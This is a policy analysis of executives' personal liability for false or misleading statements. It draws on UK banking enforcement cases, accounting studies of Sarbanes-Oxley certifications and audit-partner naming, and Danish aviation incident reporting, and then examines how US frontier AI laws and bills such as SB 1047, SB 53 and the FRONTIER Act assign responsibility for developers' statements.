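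Mishcon de Reya's *Upper Tribunal upholds FCA's prohibition against Jes Staley* (2025) highlights the Tribunal's description of Staley's "difficult dilemma". He could disclose the truth and risk his career, or let the letter mislead the regulator. Executives face the same choice when candor could harm them and discovery seems unlikely. If Staley forgot that JPMorgan still had his emails, he probably underestimated the chance of discovery.

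The Tribunal upheld the ban and found that Staley had breached three conduct rules, which required him to act with integrity, be open and cooperative with regulators, and disclose what they would reasonably expect to hear. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2025) set the fine at £1,107,306.92. Comsure's *Upper Tribunal upholds Jes Staley ban, former CEO of Barclays* (2025) reports that the Tribunal had reduced the fine because Barclays had since decided to withhold deferred shares that Staley might have received.

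If prosecutors had charged Staley under section 1001, the American false-statements law, his lawyers could have argued that "close" and "well before" were too vague to be false. That defense would have been much weaker under rules that require openness as well as accuracy. The case gives executives reason to think that a vague answer can be as dangerous as a lie, at least when someone else has the evidence.

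Staley was not the kind of executive Parliament designed the regime for. He knew the facts himself, so nobody needed a written map of responsibilities to work out who should answer for the letter. He also had unusually good reason to take the regulators seriously, because they had fined him £642,430 in 2018 over his response to a whistleblower's letter. That penalty did not make him candid when he approved the misleading letter the following year, though one man's behavior is weak evidence about deterrence in general.

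### Carlos Abarca and the supplier that was not ready

Regulators applied the regime to Carlos Abarca, though nobody accused him of lying. He was chief information officer of TSB, a British bank that moved its customers' accounts to a new computer platform in April 2018. The move went badly wrong and affected 5.2 million customers, some of whom waited more than six months for normal service. The bank paid £32.7 million in compensation, and regulators fined it £48.65 million, according to Financial Planning Today's *PRA fines TSB's ex-information head for IT failings*.

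TSB relied on SABIS, a technology company in the same banking group, to operate the new platform. Abarca was responsible for TSB's compliance with the PRA's outsourcing rules. Before the move, he assured TSB's board that the supplier was ready. The Bank of England, which includes the PRA, listed three things he had failed to do:

- have SABIS's ability and capacity adequately reassessed as the project went on
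- ensure that TSB obtained enough assurance from SABIS about its readiness
- consider properly whether to investigate further before giving the board his own assurance.

Eight weeks before the move, SABIS's system for managing its own suppliers still did not fully comply with TSB's outsourcing policy, according to the technology news site The Stack. SABIS had acknowledged a gap in its controls that was "proving difficult to close".

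The PRA found that Abarca had breached the senior managers' duty to take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2023) set his fine at £116,600, which fell to £81,620 because he settled early. Because of the settlement, no tribunal tested the PRA's reasoning.

Abarca gave his assurance to his board, not to a regulator, but the same test would apply to a manager who passed a supplier's wrong figure to the PRA. The process resembled sub-certification, in that the supplier reassured Abarca and he reassured the board. The PRA did not have to show that he knew the platform was not ready.

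Managers could draw two different lessons from the decision. The first and third failings concern what Abarca found out about SABIS, and a manager can avoid them only by investigating. The second concerns assurance, and a manager seeking protection might respond by collecting more signed letters. The PRA did not regard a supplier's word as enough on its own, which is some evidence that a good paper trail does not always satisfy the regulator. This evidence comes from one settled case, though, and Macfarlanes' *PRA takes enforcement action under the Senior Managers Certification Regime* notes that the PRA criticized Abarca for his own actions. The case did not decide how far a manager must answer for failings by subordinates.

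### What firms told the regulators

British authorities have published four large collections of evidence about the regime. The table separates the complaints from the claims about better behavior.

| Review | Who answered | Claims of better behavior | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA stocktake, 2019 | 45 interviewees at 15 banking firms, plus trade and official bodies | Senior managers could explain what they were accountable for | Uncertainty about "reasonable steps"; early fear |
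| PRA evaluation, 2020 | 120 of the 140 firms invited | 94% of senior managers saw better behavior in the industry | Half of firms saw more risk aversion |
| FCA consultation paper, 2025 | 140 responses to a 2023 discussion paper | 71% agreed that safety, soundness and conduct had improved | Burdensome processes; some self-protection |
| Treasury response, 2026 | 58 responses, mostly from firms and industry bodies | A small minority said that certifying staff reinforced accountability | Repeated assessments and frequent updates to documents |

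The positive results are consistent, but they come from people with an interest in the answers. The FCA's *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* relied on interviews that FCA staff did not check against documents. In the PRA's survey, executives were describing their own industry's behavior to their regulator, and 83% of them said that their own working practices or those of their immediate colleagues had improved. The PRA admitted that the results of such a survey should be treated with caution.

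In *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR*, Reid objected that the PRA had surveyed less than 10% of the 1,500 firms it regulates. The main problem is the bias that comes from the regulator asking the questions, which a larger survey by the PRA would also have had. The sample size matters less, since 120 well-chosen firms can represent 1,500 fairly well.

Employees' answers are somewhat better evidence, because staff had less reason than their bosses to make the regime look good. The Banking Standards Board, an industry-funded body separate from the regulators, asked staff at its member firms whether their senior leaders took responsibility, "especially if things go wrong". The share who agreed rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in 2019. The regime may not have caused this rise, since the mix of firms in the survey changed over those years and there was no comparison group outside the regime. Most firms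 in the FCA's stocktake also said they had started trying to change their culture before the regime began.

None of the headline figures measures candor toward regulators. The closest evidence comes from the PRA's survey questions about how the regime had affected particular activities. About 94% of firms said handovers between managers had improved and 85% said compliance training had, but only 61% said the same of misconduct reporting and 47% of whistleblowing procedures. Even by firms' own account, the regime seems to have helped more with organizing responsibilities than with exposing problems.

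Firms have also made few formal reports of misconduct by senior managers. A firm must notify the regulators when it disciplines someone for breaking a conduct rule. In about four and a half years, the PRA received 16 such notifications about senior managers, which it called a modest number. This could mean that senior managers behaved well, that firms did not discipline those who misbehaved, or that firms disciplined them without notifying the regulators.

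About 70% of supervisors in an internal PRA survey said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. In letters to firms, supervisors also increasingly asked which senior manager would deal with a particular risk. A regulator who knows whom to ask may get better answers without punishing anyone. But supervisors, like the firms, had an interest in defending the regime they were judging.

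### Paperwork and self-protection

Firms' complaints about paperwork mostly concern documents that the law requires. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) reports that large firms said certifying staff every year meant thousands of individual assessments, and that several respondents called the certificate a formality. Such documents may waste time, but they are not defensive documentation, which managers produce to shield themselves from blame.

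There is also some evidence of defensiveness. When the FCA interviewed bankers in 2019, many senior managers were reluctant to say what they thought counted as reasonable steps and wanted the regulator to tell them. A few firms described an early "culture of fear" that they said had largely gone. In the PRA's survey a year later, half the firms thought the industry had become more risk-averse, and some of them partly blamed uncertainty about how much they needed to document. In its 2025 paper, the FCA reported a minority view that some managers might work in silos and concentrate on protecting themselves.

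Firms that want lighter rules have an interest in making these complaints, but they also have an interest in telling a regulator that its regime works. Greater caution can be good at a bank, as the FCA said of firms that had tightened their approval of new products. The surveys did not distinguish between caution the regime intended, such as delaying a risky product, and caution it did not, such as waiting to tell the regulator about a loss until several lawyers have edited the letter.

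Florian Artinger, Sabrina Artinger and Gerd Gigerenzer measured self-protection more directly in *C. Y. A.* (2019), a survey of about 950 managers in a public administration. They counted a decision as defensive if a manager thought one option was best for the organization but chose another to protect themselves. About 80% of the managers admitted to at least one defensive decision in the previous year, and around a quarter of their most important decisions were defensive.

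These managers were public officials, not bankers, and the survey did not compare people with and without personal liability. The results suggest that defensive decisions are common even where no regulator can fine the manager, so some of the caution that British bankers blame on the regime would probably exist without it. Measuring how much the regime added would have required asking bankers the same question before 2016.

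### The 2025 and 2026 reforms

The government and the two regulators want to halve the regime's burden on firms. They began with rules the regulators could change themselves. Since April 24, 2026, firms have had up to six months to report changes in senior managers' responsibilities, according to the FCA's *Senior Managers & Certification Regime Review* (2026). A firm that unexpectedly loses a senior manager now has 12 weeks to apply for approval of a replacement. Previously, it had to obtain approval within that time. In July, the FCA removed overlapping certifications, which accounted for about 15% of certified roles.

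The Treasury's larger changes need an act of Parliament. It plans to remove the certification of less senior staff from the statute, which would let the regulators write simpler rules. It also plans to let firms fill some senior roles by notifying the regulators instead of seeking approval, and to repeal the statutory duty to report disciplinary action over conduct rules, leaving the regulators to decide what firms should report. The King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, included a financial services bill that would ease the regime's administrative burden, according to Forvis Mazars' *PS26/6*.

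The Treasury said a decade's experience showed that several of the statutory requirements did not improve governance or conduct. Its published evidence is mainly the opinion of the firms that have to meet those requirements. A small minority of respondents warned that standards could become inconsistent, particularly at smaller firms. The certificates may be as useless as firms say, but the consultation could not establish this because nobody appears to have measured how many unsuitable employees the annual checks caught.

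Under the reforms, senior managers must still take reasonable steps and be open with the regulators, which are the duties that matter most for false statements. The Treasury's plans would not have helped Staley or Abarca. Slower updates carry some risk because the regulator's copy of a firm's record may name the wrong person for up to six months. A supervisor with an urgent question might then go to the wrong executive first, though investigators could still reconstruct who was responsible because firms must keep a full record themselves.

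The changes could have tested the two hypotheses. If the paperwork had been distracting managers from telling regulators the truth, firms should report problems sooner and more fully once it is gone. But the measures of success in the FCA's 2025 paper were mostly the views of firms and other interested groups, the number of filings and the number of inquiries the FCA receives. None concerned how accurately or promptly firms report to the FCA.

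### No named technology executive so far

Ofcom does not appear to have brought a case against any named senior manager under the Online Safety Act. When the message board 4chan ignored its information requests, Ofcom fined the company.

That case also exposes a weakness in the law. A company that ignores Ofcom's notice names nobody, so prosecutors would have to work out which officer to pursue. The named-manager offense is therefore most useful against companies that cooperate enough to supply a name and then give false answers. A bank cannot avoid naming its senior managers this way, because it needs the regulators' permission to operate.

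## Statistical studies of what changes when a named person must sign

British bankers could say how they thought the senior-manager regime had changed them, but nobody could observe the same bankers without it. Researchers who study company accounts have a better chance of measuring an effect, because thousands of listed companies file similar reports every year, and when a company corrects its accounts, outsiders learn that the earlier version was wrong. However, most of these reports are for investors rather than a safety regulator, and lawmakers usually introduce a signature requirement along with many other rules, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

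### What investors made of the signatures

On June 27, 2002, about a month before Sarbanes-Oxley became law, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 688 large American companies to certify their companies' figures by 5:30 p.m. on August 14. If investors learned something new from the signatures, share prices should have risen at companies whose officers signed and fallen at companies whose officers did not.

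In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (2007), Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem found neither effect. They examined the companies that certified around their certification dates, and the others around August 15. They called it a "non-event" for both groups. Haslem's explanation, in a Florida State University news release (2007), was that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad".

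*CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (2006) examined the same order and reached the opposite conclusion. Companies whose officers certified had positive abnormal returns on average, meaning their shares did better than general market movements would predict. According to the paper, the oath reassured investors that the figures were credible.

It is hard to choose between the two results because a price movement in those weeks could have had several causes. All the companies faced the same deadline, in a summer of accounting scandals, and Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley while executives were still signing. Prices also reflect only what investors believed, not whether the certifications were true. HealthSouth filed a false certification on the day of the deadline.

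Some companies included a certification before the law required one. *Do CEO/CFO Certifications Provide a Signal of Credible Financial Reporting?* (2014) found that these companies were less likely than others to inflate their earnings, and suggested that the legal requirement might therefore make the remaining companies more credible. That conclusion doesn't follow, because executives with honest accounts have less to fear from signing, so the companies that volunteered were probably more honest to begin with.

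### Less manipulation of the accounts, and perhaps more of the business

An executive who wants to report a higher profit can change an estimate in the accounts, for example by assuming that more customers will pay their bills. This may make a certified report misleading. She can also change the business itself, for example by canceling advertising in December. The report is then accurate, but she has made the company slightly worse.

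Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, looked for both kinds of manipulation at 8,157 companies between 1987 and 2005. They measured the first kind using accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash its operations brought in. Some difference is normal, so they estimated the normal amount for each industry and year from companies' sales and property, and treated any remainder, positive or negative, as a sign of manipulation.

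For the second kind, they looked for unusual cash flows, production costs and spending. A factory that makes more goods than it can sell, for instance, spreads its fixed costs over more units, so each unit sold seems to cost less to make. A company can also offer deep discounts to bring sales forward, or cut research spending.

Accounting manipulation rose from 1987, was especially high in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Manipulation through business decisions had been declining before the Act and rose after it. The same shift occurred among companies that had barely met a profit target, which had the strongest motive to manipulate. The shift is plausible because an auditor can challenge an estimate but would rarely challenge a decision to cut advertising. Cohen and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of participants said they would cut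 spending on items such as research, advertising and maintenance to meet an earnings target.

The study's main weakness is that it had no comparison group of companies not subject to the law. The paper acknowledges that the scandals and the highly visible prosecutions could also have caused the decline in accounting manipulation. The results also can't separate the effect of the officers' signatures from that of the rest of the act. The paper cites a 2006 study by Lobo and Zhou that concentrated on the certification requirement and found that companies reported more conservative earnings afterward. Conservative accounts could reflect candor about bad news or just executives protecting themselves.

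Later researchers only partly confirmed the shift. Pincus, Wu and Hwang (2020), in *Did Accrual Earnings Management Decline and Real Earnings Management Increase Post-SOX?*, supported many of the original conclusions but had mixed success replicating them. The trends depended on some of the choices in the analysis design, and the link between the two kinds of manipulation was weaker after 2002. *Earnings management in the short- and long-term post-regulation periods* contradicts the shift. It reports that both kinds of manipulation fell at first, that accounting manipulation later returned to its old level, and that manipulation through business decisions stayed lower.

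The evidence for the early decline in accounting manipulation is therefore stronger than the evidence for the increase in the other kind of manipulation, but the decline may not have lasted. Displacement is still worth guarding against in technical reports, because an executive who must certify her company's test results can cancel a test that she expects the product to fail and still sign a true report. This is another reason to make her certify which planned tests the company skipped.

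### Which companies admit that their controls are weak

Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley provides a more direct test of candor. It requires managers to state in the annual report whether the company's internal controls are effective, and many companies must also have an auditor examine the controls. The company must disclose any flaw serious enough to be a "material weakness".

Researchers who count disclosures cannot normally tell whether a company that reported no weakness had none or kept quiet. *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2011) avoids this problem by examining companies that later corrected their accounts and whose controls had clearly been weak at the time of the original errors. Only 32.4% of these companies had disclosed a material weakness in their earlier reports, while the rest had told investors that their controls were effective.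 The proportion that disclosed a weakness fell over time.

Companies were less likely to disclose a weakness if they were larger, needed to raise money, used one of the biggest audit firms, or paid their auditors more for other services. They were more likely to disclose one if they were in poor financial health or had recently changed their auditor or management. A new finance chief can blame a weakness on her predecessor, so she may have less to lose by admitting it.

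Some managers may have kept quiet because they had not found the weakness. Rice and Weber point out that the results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a correction. The sample may exaggerate how common silence is, because it leaves out companies that disclosed a weakness and fixed it before it did any damage. But it also leaves out companies that successfully hid both the weakness and the resulting errors, which may have the opposite effect. Even with these gaps, the figure counts against relying on signatures, because two named officers had to certify each report and about two-thirds of the reports described weak controls as effective.

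In *Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), Rice and Weber then examined, with Biyu Wu, whether companies that had disclosed a weakness fared better than those that had not disclosed theirs. They studied 659 companies that corrected their accounts between November 2004 and the end of 2010. Beforehand, 134 had disclosed material weaknesses and 525 had not, although 314 of the 525 admitted to weaknesses once they had to correct their accounts.

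The companies that had disclosed early generally fared worse. The table's figures come from *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, a summary by the paper's publisher, the American Accounting Association.

| What happened after the correction | Increase in likelihood if the company had disclosed a weakness beforehand |
|---|---|
| Investors brought a class-action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| The company replaced its chief executive or finance chief within a year | 15–26% |
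| The company changed its auditor | 6–9% |
| The SEC took enforcement action | About 6% |

The researchers controlled for the size and duration of the accounting errors and for the stock market's reaction to the correction. They found the same pattern when they looked only at cases with evidence of deliberate misreporting. The evidence about the SEC was weaker than that about lawsuits and dismissals.

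Their explanation is that executives who disclose a weakness cannot later say they did not know about it. Prasoon Goyal's emails at Davis-Besse put him in a similar position. Weber said that penalizing companies for taking the law seriously was "certainly no way to encourage the candor the law envisions".

The companies that disclosed early may still have differed from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. A strict board, for example, might both insist on disclosure and dismiss a chief executive whose accounts were wrong. And because every company in the study had to correct its accounts, the comparison leaves out the main benefit of disclosing a weakness, which is that someone may fix it before it causes an error. The results therefore don't prove that an executive would be better off staying silent, but they do suggest that the authorities failed to penalize silence and that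 disclosure itself could hurt an executive. In the earlier example of an executive choosing between candor, a lie and a vague answer, this would discourage candor without discouraging the lie or the vague answer.

### Putting a name to the audit

Rules that make the lead audit partner's name public come closer to isolating the effect of identifying an individual, because they change relatively little else. The audit firm is responsible for its report whether or not the public knows the partner's name.

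Britain has required the lead partner to sign the audit report personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, and with companies in the United States and other European countries. In the first year, auditors issued more qualified reports, which express reservations about the accounts. In one test with 2,104 observations, unexplained accruals fell by about 4% of a company's assets relative to the comparison group. Audit fees also rose.

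This is some of the best evidence that a personal signature improves a report. But the rule took effect during a severe recession, which may have affected British companies differently from those elsewhere. A study of a similar rule in the Netherlands found no substantial change in audit quality.

The American rule was milder than a personal signature requirement. Since January 31, 2017, audit firms have had to name the lead partner on Form AP, which they file separately with the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), up to 35 days after the audit report. The partner still signs the report in the firm's name. The PCAOB originally considered requiring a personal signature, partly because it thought signing would make partners feel more accountable. The large audit firms objected that partners already felt accountable and that greater personal liability would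 lead them to order unnecessary work.

Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found that audit quality and fees rose in the first year of the American rule and that audits finished sooner. Later research made the rule's success less clear.

In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) also began by comparing the same companies one year before and one year after the change. The samples ranged from 2,203 to 3,226 companies, depending on the measure. Some measures improved, but auditors also seemed more likely to give a wrong opinion on a company's internal controls. The researchers then checked whether the same changes had occurred at companies the rule should not have affected.

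One comparison group was large companies that had already identified their audit partner in materials from annual shareholder meetings. The researchers searched company websites by hand and found 167 that had done so for their 2016 meetings. The second group was companies that had received their audit reports shortly before the rule took effect. If naming the partner had improved audits, audits of the newly affected companies should have improved more than those of either group.

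Eight of the nine measures of audit quality did not improve, but companies newly subject to the rule did recognize bad news in their earnings sooner. Their audit fees rose by about 4% relative to companies that had already named their partners, but did not change significantly relative to the second comparison group.

The American study was large enough to show that an improvement as big as the British one was unlikely. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95% confidence interval for unexplained accruals ran from a fall of 1.9% of assets to a rise of 1.4%, while the British estimate was a fall of 4.1%. Different methods probably don't fully explain the gap, because Chan Li co-wrote both papers and the American one deliberately followed parts of the British design.

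The American partners did not personally sign anything, which may be why the rule had so little effect. They already faced lawsuits and sanctions from their regulator, so publishing their names may have added little pressure. But Cunningham and colleagues could observe only the first year, and investors might need several years to judge a partner's record. Early studies found no significant market reaction when audit firms filed the forms, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024).

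Naming partners may instead have made some of them defensive. An auditor who doubts that a company can stay in business adds a "going concern" warning to the report. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (Abbott, Boland and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors issued more of these warnings after the rule took effect, and that more of the warnings were false alarms. A warning protects the partner if the company fails, but it can make banks reluctant to lend and so hasten bankruptcy.

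Of these studies, this one comes closest to measuring defensive reporting by a named individual. Its main weakness is that a new accounting standard on how managers disclose doubts about a company's survival took effect at about the same time. Some of the extra going-concern warnings may therefore have come from that standard instead of from partners' fear of exposure. Cunningham and colleagues did not use these warnings as a measure of audit quality for this reason.

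### Why annual reports doubled in length

Defensive documentation should be visible in the text of reports. In *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (2017), Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence examined 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 American companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median length rose from about 23,000 words to nearly 50,000. The reports also became more repetitive and harder to read, and contained fewer specific names, dates and figures relative to their length.

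To find out what companies had added, the researchers used a program that sorts text into topics by which words tend to appear together. It identified 150 topics, most of which hardly grew. The table shows the three that grew most, along with the officers' certification of internal controls.

| Topic | Growth in median length, 1996–97 to 2012–13 |
|---|---|
| Fair value of assets, and write-downs | 4,317 words |
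| Internal controls | 2,216 words |
| Risk factors | 2,093 words |
| Officers' certification of internal controls | 38 words |

Very little of this growth came directly from making executives sign. The estimate is larger if it includes the text on internal controls, which the two officers vouch for. That text and the certification together account for about a fifth of the growth in the 15 topics that grew most. But section 404 would have required companies to discuss their controls even if no executive had faced personal liability. The fair-value text, which grew most, mainly reflects an accounting standard.

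Differences in companies' risk of being sued did not explain the trend either. This counts against the idea that fear of liability made reports longer, but it is weak evidence about executives, because a company can face many lawsuits that never threaten them personally. Fear could also have changed the wording of every section without adding a separate topic. The study cannot measure that effect because it has no comparison group of companies whose executives did not have to sign.

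The added text does resemble defensive documentation in one respect, because much of it tells the reader very little. One typical passage warns that a control system "can provide only reasonable, not absolute, assurance". Companies for which the new requirements were less relevant often responded with especially standardized and repetitive text. *The Ever-Expanding 10-K*, on CLS Blue Sky Blog, summarizes an earlier version of the research, which found that by 2013 the median report repeated about 3,300 words verbatim from one section to another. The discussion of internal controls did not appear to give investors new information when companies filed their reports, but the discussion of risks did.

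The researchers mention that some people blame badly coordinated rules and corporate lawyers' advice to disclose every detail in case of a lawsuit. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding in such a broad study. It seems that companies added most of the extra text because regulators asked for it, while the companies' caution probably made the text less useful.

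### Denmark's protection for people who report mistakes

Denmark tried the opposite approach in aviation. In 2001, its parliament created a confidential reporting system in which pilots and air traffic controllers had to report incidents, including their own mistakes, but could not face penalties for what they reported. Anyone who broke the confidentiality of a report could face punishment, according to *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, an article on the aviation-safety reference site SKYbrary.

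Publicity had reduced reporting under the old system. In 1997, a freedom-of-information law forced the aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports, and airlines and other operators complained. By 1998, the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to 2007 slides by Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration. The authority began discussing a new system with the transport ministry in 1998, and parliament approved the change unanimously.

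The number of flight reports rose by more than 75% after the new law, according to a Danish paper for the ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency. The paper covers August 2001 to July 2003. A new form for air traffic controllers also brought in many reports of a type of incident they had not previously reported. In 2002, the authority received 3,617 reports of all kinds.

In 1998, the pilots of a Delta Air Lines jet taking off from Amsterdam in poor visibility had to brake when they saw another plane being towed across the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and a court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. Moxon, a journalist for FlightGlobal, reported that the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol blamed the prosecution for a 50% drop in incident reports.

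Neither country ran a controlled experiment. Denmark introduced immunity and confidentiality at the same time as it made reporting compulsory, so some of the increase may have come from the duty to report or from the new forms. The increase could also reflect more incidents, or more reporting of trivial ones. But reporting in Denmark fell when the authority lost the power to keep reports secret and rose after parliament restored it, which makes coincidence less likely. The earlier fall followed a loss of confidentiality rather than a new punishment, so immunity alone might have achieved less.

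The Danish law also protected people who told the authority about a mistake, which is different from protecting people who lie about one. Once the law rules out punishment and publicity, a controller who reports a near miss may lose little, but an executive who reports a defect may still have to recall the product, and so still has a reason to stay silent.

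## Individuals in AI laws and bills, 2024 to 2026

American lawmakers began writing rules for the most capable AI models in 2024, and they could have copied any of these methods of holding individuals liable. California nearly adopted one of the strictest, a certification that an executive would sign under penalty of perjury. Later laws and bills mostly penalize the frontier developer, the company that trains such a model.

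### California's perjury clause

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024 to make developers of the largest AI models guard against catastrophic harm. According to the California Legislature's summary of one version, a developer would have had to certify its compliance each year, with the signature of its chief technology officer or someone more senior. In the summary of another version, the officer would have signed "under penalty of perjury". The certification would have gone to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division.

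Developers could avoid the certification for exempt models. To qualify for the exemption under the early version, a developer had to rule out that its model had or came close to having a hazardous capability, with a margin for safety and later modifications. Otherwise, it had to meet several requirements, including being able to shut the model down promptly. An inspector could test a claim about shutdown fairly easily, so a false certification on that point would have been risky.

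Perjury in California carries two to four years in prison, but the person must know the statement is false. A chief technology officer whose staff had misled her would not have been guilty. The perjury clause mattered because the federal false-statements law does not ordinarily cover filings made only to a state.

In June 2024, Y Combinator, which invests in startups, circulated a letter claiming that under the bill, AI developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. Anjney Midha, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a similar claim on a podcast. Wiener replied that the perjury clause applied only to people who deliberately lied to the government. The Brookings Institution, a think tank, listed the jail claim among misrepresentations of the bill.

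Wiener was right that poor foresight is not perjury under the law. But an honest officer could still have worried about signing, because compliance with a safety law involves judgments as well as facts, and after a disaster a prosecutor might treat a disputed judgment as a lie. She could have responded by demanding more evidence from the engineers or more paperwork from the lawyers.

In August 2024, Wiener replaced the perjury clause with civil penalties, which left no criminal penalties in the bill. The final version still required the chief technology officer or a more senior executive to sign an annual statement of compliance, this time for the state attorney general. The statement had to describe how the signer verified compliance, including the materials she reviewed and the outside parties she relied on.

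That last requirement was a good idea, but later bills did not include it. An officer who had only collected assurances from her staff would have had to admit it in writing, and the attorney general could have checked her account against the company's files. It also would have held her accountable for her process, the kind of accountability that Lerner and Tetlock found more likely to encourage careful thought. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so the requirement was never tested. He objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them.

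### The state laws that passed

California, New York and Illinois have since enacted frontier AI laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026). All three penalize the company. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation. It requires large developers to describe their internal governance, but not to name an executive responsible for it. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 required a developer's safety protocol to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but being designated did not expose them to a penalty. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after lawmakers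 agreed to bring it closer to California's.

### Anthropic's responsible officer

In 2025, the AI developer Anthropic released its *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, a two-page outline for legislation. The proposal would require each covered company to write a "secure development framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. That framework would have to identify a "primarily responsible corporate officer" for implementing and complying with it.

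The company would also have to certify that it complied and, before releasing a model, confirm that it had implemented the framework. The outline would ban "intentionally false or materially misleading statements" about compliance and let the attorney general seek civil penalties for material violations.

The proposal requires a named officer and a certification, but the company makes the certification, so the officer need not sign anything. She also has no duty to take reasonable steps, unlike a British senior manager, and the outline provides no penalty for her personally. Naming her would still be useful, because a regulator with an urgent question would know whom to ask and an employee who had found a problem would know whom to tell. The requirement would also have been a small burden for Anthropic, which already had an executive with a similar job, called the Responsible Scaling Officer.

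The outline gives companies a 30-day right to cure, which should encourage candor by letting them correct honest mistakes without penalty. If the right also covered deliberate lies, however, an executive could lie, wait to see whether anyone noticed, and correct the statement without penalty if someone did. A legislature could avoid this by limiting the right to errors the company reports before an investigator finds them.

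Anthropic has since circulated a longer draft bill to members of Congress, and Politico published the draft in October 2026. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, calls it much weaker than the leading House bill of the time and says it reads as though the company had put its business interests first.

### What the FRONTIER Act says about false statements

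That House bill was the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party, including Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that the two had released a few weeks earlier.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require a developer to publish a transparency report whenever it released a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report would cover eleven subjects, from routine details such as the release date and supported languages to safety information such as each assessment of catastrophic risk, its results, and how far outsiders took part.

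A developer could not "knowingly make an inaccurate statement about, or convey a false impression regarding" any of these subjects. The words "false impression" cover misleading statements, so a developer could not defend one as literally true, as the borrower in *Thompson* did. The ban does not require the statement to be material. In principle, a developer would violate it by publishing a list of supported languages that it knew was wrong, though the attorney general seems unlikely to sue over that.

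The ban has an exception for statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances". This could matter more for companies than for individuals, because a person who knows that a statement is inaccurate can seldom make it in good faith. In a company, an engineer might know that a result in a report is wrong when the person who wrote the report does not. If a court treated the engineer's knowledge as the company's, the company could still argue that the writer acted in good faith. It would also have to show that the statement was reasonable, which would be difficult if nobody had asked the engineers to check it. The exception therefore gives companies a reason to have reports checked before publishing them.

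The penalty is a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A false statement that stayed on a company's website for 30 days could cost the company up to $30 million. The fine applies to a "frontier developer", which the bill defines as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a frontier model. An employee who knowingly wrote the false statement would not be fined under this provision.

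The bill treats other filings differently:

- Developers that meet certain revenue and spending thresholds must register with the Commerce Department. False information in the registration costs $10,000 a day.
- The very largest developers must tell the department how they have responded to an outside assessment. A material misrepresentation or omission in that response costs up to $1 million a day.
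- A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model or loss of control over it, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it occurred. The bill has no separate ban on false statements in these reports.

Neither of the first two penalties mentions knowledge, so they resemble the NRC's accuracy rule for nuclear companies. The lack of a ban on false incident reports matters less because a developer would submit the reports to a federal department, so Section 1001 would apply, including to individuals. Section 1001 would be harder to apply to a transparency report, because a developer normally publishes it on its own website. Prosecutors would have to argue that a publication required by federal law and overseen by the Commerce Department is within the department's jurisdiction.

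### Signatures from outsiders

The FRONTIER Act would require two people to sign certifications, neither of them an employee of the developer. Large developers, those with at least $1 billion in AI development spending and more than $50 million in revenue over three years, would have to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would report on whether the company had substantially followed its own safety framework, and the lead auditor would sign a certification of the results.

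Very large developers, with at least $10 billion in spending and more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, would also need a licensed "independent verification organization". This assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards were adequate, at least every six months. Its lead partner would have to certify that:

- the report is accurate and omits no material information
- the organization was qualified to do the assessment
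- it has no conflicts of interest
- the assessment followed the department's regulations.

The first statement is stronger than anything a chief executive certifies under section 302 of Sarbanes-Oxley, because it lacks the qualifier "based on my knowledge". Yet the lead partner would face little personal risk under the bill. An assessor may not "knowingly" make a material misrepresentation, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers. The assessor's main risk is losing its license. The bill also protects it from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless a victim proves, by clear and convincing evidence, that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A partner who deliberately lied could still face prosecution under section 1001, since the report goes directly to the Commerce Department.

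The July bill does not require an equivalent signature from the developer's own officers. The auditor must examine whether the company has designated and empowered senior staff to implement its framework, but the bill does not make those staff certify anything. The registration must name three contacts, one of whom, possibly a junior lawyer, is responsible for receiving inquiries. No executive has to sign the company's response to its assessor, even though that response could expose the company to fines of $1 million a day.

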